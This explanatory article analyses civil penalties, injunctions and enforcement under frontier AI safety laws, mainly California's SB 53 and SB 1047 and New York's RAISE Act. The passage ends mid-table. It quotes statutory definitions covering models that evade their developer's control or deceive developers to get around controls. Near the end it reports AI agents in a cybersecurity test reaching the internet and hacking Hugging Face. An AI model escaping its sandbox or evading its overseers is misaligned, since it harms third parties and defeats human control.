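# Civil penalties and injunctions under frontier AI safety laws

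## How an attorney general enforces a safety statute

Frontier AI safety laws are state statutes that regulate the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The first in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin, was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a third, similar law in July 2026.

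These laws require developers to publish how they guard against catastrophes, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. If a large developer doesn't comply, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which is money a court orders the violator to pay the state. The other main tool of public enforcement is the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Because a penalty comes after a violation, it protects the public only to the extent that the prospect of paying it deters companies from breaking the law. An injunction can stop dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, if the attorney general learns of the danger in time and has legal grounds to seek one.

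### What the laws require

The California, New York and Illinois statutes use mostly the same terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois act, gives the same two thresholds for all three states. Every large frontier developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements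 about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

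SB 53 sets a civil penalty for four violations: not publishing or sending a required document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with the developer's own framework. The RAISE Act's penalty clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), lists the same four. In both states, only large frontier developers face the penalty. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't.

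Most of these penalties apply to failures of disclosure or broken promises rather than to harm itself. If a model contributes to a mass poisoning, but its developer followed its framework, told the truth about it and reported on time, SB 53 provides no penalty for that developer. Another developer that submits a complete and accurate incident report on day 16, one day late, has broken the law. Harm matters indirectly, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or some other harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

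### Penalties, damages and fines

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. In California, New York and Illinois, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. The office defends the state in court, advises its agencies and sues on the public's behalf, often in the name of "the People". Under many consumer laws, local prosecutors can also bring such suits, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53. The RAISE Act creates no right for private persons to sue over violations.

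Under these statutes, the attorney general recovers civil penalties, which go to the state and don't require anyone to have suffered a loss. The Justice Department's *Jury Trial In Civil Action*, a page from its manual for federal prosecutors, describes a penalty as "deterrent not compensation", citing a 1913 Supreme Court decision. Damages go to a victim and depend on the size of the victim's loss. A family that lost someone in an AI-related accident would have to bring its own suit under ordinary injury law and prove that loss. Legislatures can let the attorney general seek both. Another part of New York's business law, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547*, lets the attorney general separately seek damages, the return of money to those who lost it, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to 5,000 dollars per violation.

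A criminal fine also goes to the state, but only after a prosecutor proves the case beyond a reasonable doubt and obtains a conviction. A civil penalty case cannot lead to a conviction or prison.

Alongside its civil penalty, the RAISE Act has a fine that an agency can impose without first going to court. Large frontier developers must file with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services a disclosure statement that names their owners and contact persons. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), that office may, after notice and a hearing, fine a developer 1,000 dollars for each day that a statement is missing or false information stands uncorrected. For more serious failures, such as ignoring a safety framework, the attorney general has to persuade a court to impose a penalty.

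### From subpoena to judgment

The attorney general first has to learn of a possible violation. In California, employees who work on critical safety risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the office that receives incident reports to consider passing them on to the attorney general. Illinois developers will have to send incident reports directly to the attorney general, along with the findings of a yearly independent audit that becomes mandatory in 2028.

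The attorney general then investigates, mainly by subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a subpoena clause, so the power comes from general law. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue subpoenas before any lawsuit is filed. New York's Executive Law gives its attorney general a similar power in cases of repeated or persistent illegality. A company can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a subpoena. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, which is useful in an investigation.

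If the evidence is good enough, the attorney general files a complaint that sets out the facts, the provisions the company allegedly broke and the remedies the state wants. The complaint does not have to name a sum. In 2015 four California district attorneys sued Nationwide Biweekly Administration, a debt payment service, over misleading marketing, and asked for up to 2,500 dollars per violation without giving a total. The company later told the state's highest court that the government was seeking more than 19.25 billion dollars, which would require 7.7 million violations at the maximum rate. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020), in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court*, called this hyperbole, since trial judges have broad but not unlimited discretion to set a reasonable amount. The penalty cannot exceed the maximum rate multiplied by the number of violations, and courts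 often award far less.

At trial, the state must prove that the violation more likely than not happened, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. If it does, the court sets the amount of the penalty. Some statutes list factors for the court to consider. California's unfair competition law, the statute at issue in the Nationwide case, lists the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, their persistence and duration, and the defendant's willfulness, assets, liabilities and net worth. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list only the severity of the violation.

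The losing side can appeal. Appellate courts generally decide questions of law afresh but defer more to the trial judge on the amount of the penalty. In California, if a judge tried the case without a jury, either party can request a written statement of the factual and legal basis for the decision, which makes the reasoning easier to challenge or defend on appeal.

Many cases settle before trial. The company agrees to pay or to change its conduct, often without admitting anything, and the parties may ask a judge to enter the agreement as a judgment so that a court can enforce it. The penalties that judges impose after trial affect how much companies will pay to settle. In 1977, officials of the federal Environmental Protection Agency wrote to Congress that judges should set penalties far enough above what the agency would have accepted in settlement to give violators a reason to settle.

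### Who decides: judge or jury

The leading case on which questions go to a judge and which to a jury is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tull v. United States* (1987). Tull, a real estate developer, had dumped fill on land on the island of Chincoteague, Virginia, without a permit. The federal Clean Water Act allowed a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per day of violation, and the government demanded the maximum, $22.89 million. Tull admitted the dumping but denied that the sites were wetlands, and he asked for a jury. The trial judge refused, heard the case alone for 15 days, found against him and imposed a penalty of $325,000, about 1.4 percent of the government's demand.

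The Supreme Court held that Tull was entitled to a jury, but only on whether he had broken the law. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves jury trial for the kinds of cases that English courts of law heard in the eighteenth century. Courts of equity, where judges sat without juries, issued injunctions and ordered the return of property. Punitive remedies belonged to the courts of law, and the justices found this penalty punitive, noting that the trial judge had imposed $35,000 for one site on which Tull had made no profit.

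The majority in *Tull* reasoned that Congress could have fixed the amount of the penalty itself, so it could also delegate that choice to judges, who are used to weighing many factors at once. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with this part of the ruling. He pointed out that a legislature could also fix the damages in a private lawsuit, but it would not follow that a judge may set them when the legislature has left the figure open. He knew of no precedent for a civil case in which a jury found liability and a court set the sum. Only Justice John Paul Stevens joined him, and the federal rule became that a jury decides liability and a judge sets the penalty.

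The Seventh Amendment right to a jury applies only in federal court, so state courts need not follow it. In the Nationwide case, the California Supreme Court held that a judge alone tries government suits under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, even when the government seeks penalties. The court reasoned that these statutes are so broad that applying them, for example to decide whether a business practice is "unfair", calls for the flexible judgment of a court of equity, and that a jury could not easily apply such a standard. It expressly did not decide whether the same rule applies to other statutes.

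A penalty suit under SB 53 looks closer to *Tull*. The penalty clause provides for neither injunctions nor restitution, and much of the dispute would be factual, such as when the company discovered an incident or whether it ran a test that its framework had promised. Justice Leondra Kruger, who agreed with the outcome in the Nationwide case on narrower grounds, wrote that government suits for civil penalties generally carry a jury right under California's constitution too. A developer would therefore have a respectable argument for a jury trial on liability. A judge would decide any claim the attorney general added under the unfair competition law.

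### Injunctions and contempt

Injunctions come in three kinds, which differ mainly in how long they last. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that lasts days or weeks, and a judge can sometimes grant it before hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction lasts until the court has decided the case. A permanent injunction is part of the final judgment. The first two require a judge to act on incomplete evidence, and courts apply special tests before granting them.

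Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks being held in contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge tries to compel obedience by imposing a fine that grows each day, or by jailing an individual, until the person or company complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. An injunction can therefore lead to payments too, but a company cannot just pay and continue the violation, since a judge can keep increasing the sanctions.

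*Tull* illustrates the difference. The trial judge suspended $250,000 of the $325,000 penalty on condition that Tull restore a waterway he had filled in. Tull objected that he would have to buy back land for more than $700,000, which left him no choice but to pay the suspended amount. The judge refused to change the order. If Tull's figures were right, paying the $250,000 was cheaper than restoring the waterway.

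Starting in 1933, California's unfair competition law let prosecutors obtain injunctions, including against a person who was only "proposing to perform" an unlawful act, but it did not provide for penalties. In 1972 the attorney general and the district attorneys told the legislature that injunctions alone did not deter future fraud, and the legislature added a civil penalty.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act authorize an attorney general to seek civil penalties but not injunctions. SB 53 provides for injunctions only when a whistleblower seeks one against an employer's retaliation. Its terms favor the whistleblower, who needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An attorney general who believes that a developer is about to release a dangerous model in breach of its own framework would have to find grounds for an injunction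 in another law, such as the unfair competition law, because both acts preserve remedies under other laws.

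## California's SB 1047: penalties tied to training cost, and court-ordered shutdown

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The two houses amended it ten times, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and passed it on 28 and 29 August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court ever applied it. Amendments to its enforcement section changed how the maximum penalty was calculated, whether harm had to occur before enforcement, and when a court could order a developer to shut down a model.

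The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million, and some fine-tuned (further trained) versions of those models. Before training, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and build the means to shut it down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this, roughly, as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model's own largely unsupervised criminal conduct. Unlike SB 53, the bill also banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer could violate SB 1047 through carelessness alone, before anyone was hurt.

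### How the enforcement section changed

The table compares four texts of the bill.

| Date of text | Maximum penalty (first violation / later ones) | Condition on the penalty | Orders named | Condition on the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | 10% / 30% of development cost, excluding labor | None | Injunction, deletion, full shutdown | Injunction and deletion: harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Shutdown: none |
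| 5 June 2024 | 10% / 30% of the cost of training compute at market prices | None, but no penalties for violations before 2026 | Injunction, deletion, full shutdown | Injunction and deletion: death, bodily harm, property harm, theft, or an imminent risk or threat. Shutdown: an imminent threat, for violations before 2026 only |
| 3 July 2024 | As in June | None, but no penalties for violations before 2026 | Orders to modify, shut down or delete | The model has caused death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or is an imminent risk or threat |
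| 22 August 2024 and final | As in June | The violation causes death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or is an imminent risk or threat | "Injunctive or declaratory relief" | None in the bill |

The California Legislature's April version of SB 1047 required the attorney general to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. The June version used "may" instead of "shall", which let the attorney general decide whether to sue.

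The July text, recorded in the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, put shutdown orders under the same condition as other injunctions. A court could issue either only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. The penalty clause had no such condition, so a developer could owe 10 percent of its compute cost for a violation that hurt nobody.

In August, legislators removed the condition on injunctions and applied it to the percentage penalty instead. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the state could collect that penalty only if the violation caused one of the listed harms or was itself an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

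If a developer never filed the yearly statement in which a senior officer vouches for its compliance, and no harm resulted, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the compute cost under the July text, but a court could not use the injunction clause to make the company file. Under the final text, there would be no penalty, but a court could order the filing, and the company would be in contempt if it ignored the order.

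A planned release of a dangerous model is a harder case. Suppose the attorney general learns that a developer's own tests show its model giving useful help with a pathogen, and that the safeguards don't work. Under the July version of the bill, a judge would have had to find that the model was an imminent risk before granting an injunction. Under the final version, the judge would have applied California's ordinary test for injunctions. Both versions allowed suits over violations but didn't mention threatened violations, so the state would probably have had to identify a duty the developer had already broken. That would often have been possible, since many of the duties began before training.

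### What the cap came to

For a model with $100 million of training compute, about the cheapest the bill covered, penalties were capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the caps were $100 million and $300 million.

These amounts add up across violations, so the cap for four is 10 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 100 percent of the model's compute cost. The bill set no overall ceiling for developers, although it limited auditors and the operators of large computing clusters to $10 million for related violations. It didn't define a "subsequent" violation. If that meant one committed after a court had found an earlier violation, four violations tried together would all count as first ones, and the cap for a model with $100 million in compute costs would be $40 million instead of $100 million.

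The final text of the bill also left the penalty cap unclear for fine-tuned models. It covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cap depended on "the quantity of computing power used to train the covered model". If that meant only the computing power used for fine-tuning, the cap for a first violation could be as low as about $1 million. If it included the original training, the cap would be at least $11 million.

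SB 1047 gave judges no guidance on how to set a penalty below the cap, whereas SB 53 tells them to consider the severity of the violation. SB 1047 did list four considerations, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors, but they concerned only whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and so whether it had broken the law.

### Training cost as a measure of danger and of wealth

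Basing penalties on training cost has some advantages. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage if something goes wrong. A penalty set as a percentage of training cost also rises automatically as training budgets grow, while a legislature would have to amend the statute to raise a fixed sum.

The switch in June to market prices made the figure easier to verify. Under the April text, the court would have had to work out what the company spent on development, largely from the company's own books. A developer that owns its chips or buys computing power from an affiliate has a lot of freedom in how it records those expenses. With market prices, the court would need only the amount of compute and the going rental rate. The blogger thezvi disliked other changes made that month but welcomed this one in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*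 because it blocked creative accounting. The switch also narrowed the base for penalties by excluding other development spending, such as data.

Training cost is a loose measure of danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, acknowledged that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, while models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be completely harmless. It also pointed out that if the price of a 10^26 training run fell below $100 million, such models would fall outside the bill even if they proved dangerous. Falling prices also lower the penalty cap, so if computing power becomes half as expensive, the next developer to train an equally dangerous model faces half the maximum penalty.

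The cap also stayed fixed once training ended, even if the developer later made the model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, removing its safeguards or offering it to millions more people. A judge could take these changes into account, but only up to the cap. The cap was small compared with the harms that the bill was written for. For the $100 million model, the maximum for a first violation was 2 percent of the $500 million in damage that counted as a critical harm. The attorney general could seek damages on top of the penalty, including punitive damages. Whether such sums deter anyone also depends on how likely violators are to get caught.

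Training cost works better as a measure of ability to pay, though not for every company. A firm that can raise $1 billion for a training run can probably find $100 million for a penalty. But it has already spent the training money and may never earn it back. A start-up that has put all its investors' money into one model would face the same cap as a conglomerate that trained a similar model out of a month's profits. A penalty that barely affects the conglomerate could bankrupt the start-up. Revenue would track ability to pay more closely, but a company with high revenue can have a harmless model.

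The bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to limit liability unreasonably and this would frustrate recovery.

### Orders to modify, shut down or delete a model

The three orders named in the July text differ in severity. An order to modify might require better safeguards and leave the model on the market. A full shutdown, as defined in the final text, meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and any copies or modified versions under the developer's control. The developer could resume both if the court lifted the order. Deletion would permanently destroy the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does, so the developer would have to pay for the training again to get the model back. For the $100 million model, that would cost about ten times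 the maximum penalty for a first violation.

The words "controlled by a developer" were a response to the open-source community, whose members publish model weights for anyone to download. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. It thought liability belonged with the user who intended the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded with amendments that put the shutdown capability into the hardware a developer uses to train or run a model, and that excluded modified versions outside the developer's control. This made the duty feasible, but a shutdown order could not reach weights already on other people's computers, so a court would have to act before an openly published model was released.

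Harms much smaller than a critical harm could meet the condition in the July text. "Harm to property" had no minimum, so a model that had caused a few thousand dollars of damage would qualify, and the judge would then have to decide whether shutting it down was proportionate. If a model had not yet caused harm, the risk had to be "imminent", a word the bill didn't define. A model that could help someone make a weapon, but that nobody was known to be misusing, might not be an imminent risk until shortly before an attack.

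The final text dropped both the condition and the names of the orders. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group and one of the bill's three sponsors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he described the change as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, which he said already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary" and confirmed that the bill no longer explicitly mentioned shutdown or deletion as remedies.

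Courts could still have ordered a shutdown under the final text of SB 1047, which allowed injunctions in general terms and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The bill also banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Enforcing that ban by injunction would, in practice, have taken the model out of service, and the developer would have been able to comply because the bill required it to build a shutdown capability before training. Deletion would have been harder to justify. The ban didn't cover training or testing, so a developer that kept a dangerous model on its own servers for research could have argued that it wasn't breaking any rule. A judge would have needed another reason to order deletion, such as evidence that the developer couldn't keep the model from being stolen.

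### The dispute over enforcement before harm

Much of the debate in the summer of 2024 was over whether the state should be able to punish a developer before any harm occurred. The AI company Anthropic made the most detailed proposal. In a 23 July letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, its policy lead, Hank Dempsey, asked the legislature to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes rather than enforce the law before harm (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

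Anthropic argued that AI safety was a young field in which nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state that sued over the content of safety plans might force companies to adopt the wrong measures. It also argued that companies would have a motive to find out what prevented catastrophes if they expected to pay for them. Anthropic would still have allowed early enforcement against developers that failed to publish or implement a safety plan, lied about one, or created an imminent catastrophic risk through their conduct.

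Courts would face the problem Anthropic described. After an accident, a judge can ask which precaution would have prevented it, but if there hasn't been an accident, the judge has to decide whether a company's tests were good enough to rule out an event that has never happened, with little to go on except what other developers do. The Chamber of Commerce had raised a related objection to the June text, which let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that a model had no hazardous capabilities. They had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption.

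The committee's analysis quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that rules for frontier AI will almost certainly come too late if governments wait for concrete harms. Relying on penalties has another weakness, since a company whose model has contributed to thousands of deaths may well be insolvent by the time of the judgment. Anthropic's approach works only if companies take the threat of future liability seriously while the danger is still hypothetical.

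In June, Wiener had promised the committee that he would restructure the enforcement provisions. In August, he said the new amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Calvin attributed the new condition on penalties to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement" and maintained that the bill still protected public safety. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

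The compromise differed from Anthropic's proposals on both penalties and injunctions. Anthropic had been willing to accept early enforcement against a developer that published no safety plan. Under the final text, such a developer would owe no penalty tied to training cost unless its failure caused harm or amounted to an imminent risk, which a missing document rarely does. But the state could seek an injunction over any violation, a broader power than Anthropic had proposed.

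To use that power in time, the attorney general would have needed information before a model's release, and the bill provided only some of it. Developers would have had to submit their protocols before training began and report safety incidents within 72 hours. But their first statement of compliance, which had to include the outcome of their risk assessment, could have come as late as 30 days after release, too late for a model with published weights. To stop a release, the attorney general would have had to rely on whistleblowers or on a protocol poor enough to justify an investigation.

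### Did the bill punish only realised harm?

People argued online about whether SB 1047 punished only realised harm, and published summaries of the bill supported different answers. Some of the errors in these summaries originated in the legislature. The committee's June analysis described the penalty as a share of development cost excluding labor, although the 5 June text had already replaced this with compute cost. The analysis also stated that a shutdown was available only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but in the 5 June text that condition applied to injunctions and deletion, not to shutdown.

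Law firms also described the penalties differently. In *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers of Large-Scale* (2024), Morgan Lewis told clients in August that the amended bill allowed civil penalties only where there was actual harm or an imminent threat. Pillsbury (2024), writing after the bill had passed, gave the penalty as up to 10 percent of compute cost and 30 percent for subsequent violations, with no harm condition in that passage. A reader of Pillsbury's summary would think that a late report could cost a developer tens of millions of dollars, which was true under the July text but not under the version sent to Newsom.

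Morgan Lewis was closer, but readers may remember "only where actual harm has occurred" and forget the rest of the sentence. A violation that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety was enough for the full penalty, even if nobody was hurt. Harm didn't have to be catastrophic either, since any bodily injury or property damage caused by the violation was enough. The clause on theft didn't specify whose property it meant, so a developer whose poor security let someone steal its model weights might also have owed the penalty.

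The harm requirement applied only to the percentage penalty. Auditors and cluster operators faced smaller fixed penalties without it, as did developers that retaliated against whistleblowers. Most importantly, it didn't apply to injunctions. The final bill therefore allowed some enforcement before harm occurred, but it didn't allow a penalty of 10 percent of training compute cost for every violation.

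### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom instead objected mainly to the bill selecting models by their cost and size, regardless of their use. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for not considering whether a system operated in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. He agreed, however, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

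This argument was about which models to cover, but it also applies to the penalty cap, which used the same measure. The bill would have excluded a cheap model that did great harm, while setting the highest cap for an expensive model even if it did little. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold but caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whatever the training cost.

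## California's SB 53: up to one million dollars per violation

Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, in effect since 1 January 2026, sets out SB 53's civil penalties. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four failures for which a large frontier developer owes a penalty "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the state can collect it even if the violation caused no harm or imminent danger.

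### The four failures

A developer owes a penalty if it doesn't publish or send a "compliant document" that the act requires. The act requires four kinds, according to its full text in AGORA. The developer must publish a frontier AI framework and, within 30 days of any material change to it, the revised framework with a justification. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Finally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months.

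Because the document must be "compliant", a developer can break the law even if it publishes on time. A framework has to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A framework that omits any of them isn't compliant. But the act only requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic and sets no minimum standard, so a brief, undemanding description may be enough.

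The penalty for materially false or misleading statements also covers what a developer says about whether it follows its framework. Good faith is a defense only if the statement was also reasonable.

Failing to report a critical safety incident is another violation. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovery. Because both periods start at discovery, a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report.

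The last of the four violations is a company's failure to comply with its own framework. It is the only one that concerns how a company handles a dangerous model rather than what it writes or says about it. How much the law requires therefore depends on what the company has promised. If two developers release models without outside testing and only one had promised it, only that one owes a penalty. This gives companies a reason to promise little. They can also take a promise back, provided they publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. During those 30 days, the published version may differ from the one in use, and the act doesn't specify which one the company must follow.

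A framework can also matter in court outside penalty suits. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries in later liability cases decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

Some duties in the act carry no penalty. A large frontier developer must keep the unredacted versions of its documents for five years, but the penalty clause doesn't cover destroying them early. The developer must also review its framework at least once a year, but it can be penalized for missing a review only if its own framework promised one.

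Only the attorney general can sue, but the incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. That office can pass them on to "appropriate state agencies", but it doesn't have to. The attorney general may therefore not know about a report that arrived late or left out something important.

### What the clause doesn't settle

The act doesn't explain what makes a violation severe. A judge might consider how much harm the violation did or could have done, how long it lasted, or whether the company knew what it was doing, but neither the penalty clause nor the rest of the chapter names or ranks these factors.

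There is a good argument that severity includes potential harm. Most punishable failures will usually hurt nobody, so if severity meant only actual harm, nearly every penalty would be close to zero. The legislature also found, at the start of the act, that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Courts must construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. A developer could answer that findings are not rules, and that a court shouldn't increase a punishment for a catastrophe that never happened.

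Whether a violation was knowing fits easily under severity, since most people would call a deliberate lie worse than a careless mistake. Wealth is harder to fit in, because a late report isn't more severe when a trillion-dollar company files it, even though a penalty that would worry a smaller company might mean nothing to that one. California's unfair competition law avoids this problem by listing the defendant's assets and net worth as separate factors. SB 53 also sets no minimum penalty, so a judge who thought a violation trivial could award a token sum.

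The clause also doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a developer reports an incident 40 days late. The maximum penalty is $1 million if that is one violation, but $40 million if each day counts separately. Or suppose a company promised in its framework to test every model for biological risks, then released five models without testing them. That could be one violation or five. The federal Clean Water Act, the law in *Tull*, expressly allowed a penalty for each day of violation. SB 53 has no such wording, which supports counting a late report once. The case for counting separately is stronger for the five untested models, since each release was a new decision. California courts have had to decide how to count violations under other statutes.

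The third omission is a provision letting the state seek an injunction. The penalty clause is the only enforcement provision in the chapter. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and publish anonymized yearly summaries, but it can't order a developer to do anything.

The act does not authorize any agency to define severity or how to count violations, so judges will have to decide both unless the legislature amends the law. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of California's.

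The uncertainty affects which cases are worth bringing. An Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that hiring staff to enforce the act might cost California's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A suit over a single minor violation could easily cost the state more than it recovered, so it would make more financial sense to sue over a pattern of violations or to combine SB 53 with another law.

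### From graded penalties to a single maximum

Earlier drafts gave judges more guidance. The version of 8 July 2025 had one blank dollar amount for ordinary violations and another for willful or reckless ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, filled in the amounts and replaced these two categories with a graded scale. Wiener agreed to it, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly amended the text the day after the hearing.

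The scale set maximum penalties based on whether the developer knew it was committing a violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophe. The table compares these maximums with those in the final law.

| Violation | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
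| Unknowing, material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, material risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the draft, a developer that knowingly created a material risk of death faced the highest maximum penalty even if nobody died, and actual deaths did not raise that maximum. A developer owed no penalty for a first unknowing violation that created no material risk if it corrected the violation within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. For example, a developer that had missed a deadline for publishing a document could correct the violation by publishing it late.

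The Assembly amended the bill again on 2 and 5 September, and by the second date the severity clause had replaced the scale. For a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarized the change as a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This is correct but could mislead, because the $10 million maximum had applied only to a developer that knowingly created a material risk more than once. The maximum stayed the same for a first violation of that kind and rose by a factor of 10 or 100 for all lesser violations.

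In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that a developer might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. They had a point about paperwork, since the July draft had capped the penalty for an innocent late filing at $10,000 and let the company avoid even that. But the new clause ties the amount to severity, so a $1 million penalty for a harmless late filing would be hard to defend on appeal. The complaint about incident reports is weaker, because the final law lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

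No published source explains why legislators dropped the scale. The committee's September analysis lists the lower maximum among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't give a separate reason for replacing the steps with a general reference to severity. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the outlet asked who had made individual edits and why, a spokesperson said Wiener's office could not answer.

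The legislative history allows two interpretations. The attorney general could argue that "severity" is shorthand for the same idea, so judges should still consider what the developer knew and what risk it created. A developer could argue that the legislature considered those two tests and rejected them. The first argument seems better to the extent that the committee described the change as making the law more lenient toward developers and said nothing about making knowledge or risk irrelevant. If judges ignored both, they would have little basis for telling a serious violation from a minor one.

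The committee also called SB 53's penalty much more lenient than SB 1047's. For a model with $100 million of training compute, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was ten times SB 53's, and for a model with $1 billion of compute it was a hundred times SB 53's. But SB 53's penalty is easier to obtain, because it doesn't require harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 sets its $1 million maximum per violation, not per casualty, so comparing it with the value of human life leads to confusion. The San Francisco Public Press did this when it divided the maximum by the 50 victims of a mass-casualty event and got $20,000 per life. The bill didn't make developers liable for harm that their models cause. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that Wiener ended one message announcing his July amendments with the words "No liability". A developer would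 owe nothing if it broke none of the act's rules, but it could owe several million dollars for breaking several of them, even if nobody died.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion

The September amendments also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which mattered within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test had reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The table shows the conditions for each kind of incident in the final law and in the committee's July draft.

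| Kind of incident | Final law | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or change or theft of, model weights | Death or bodily injury results | No further condition |
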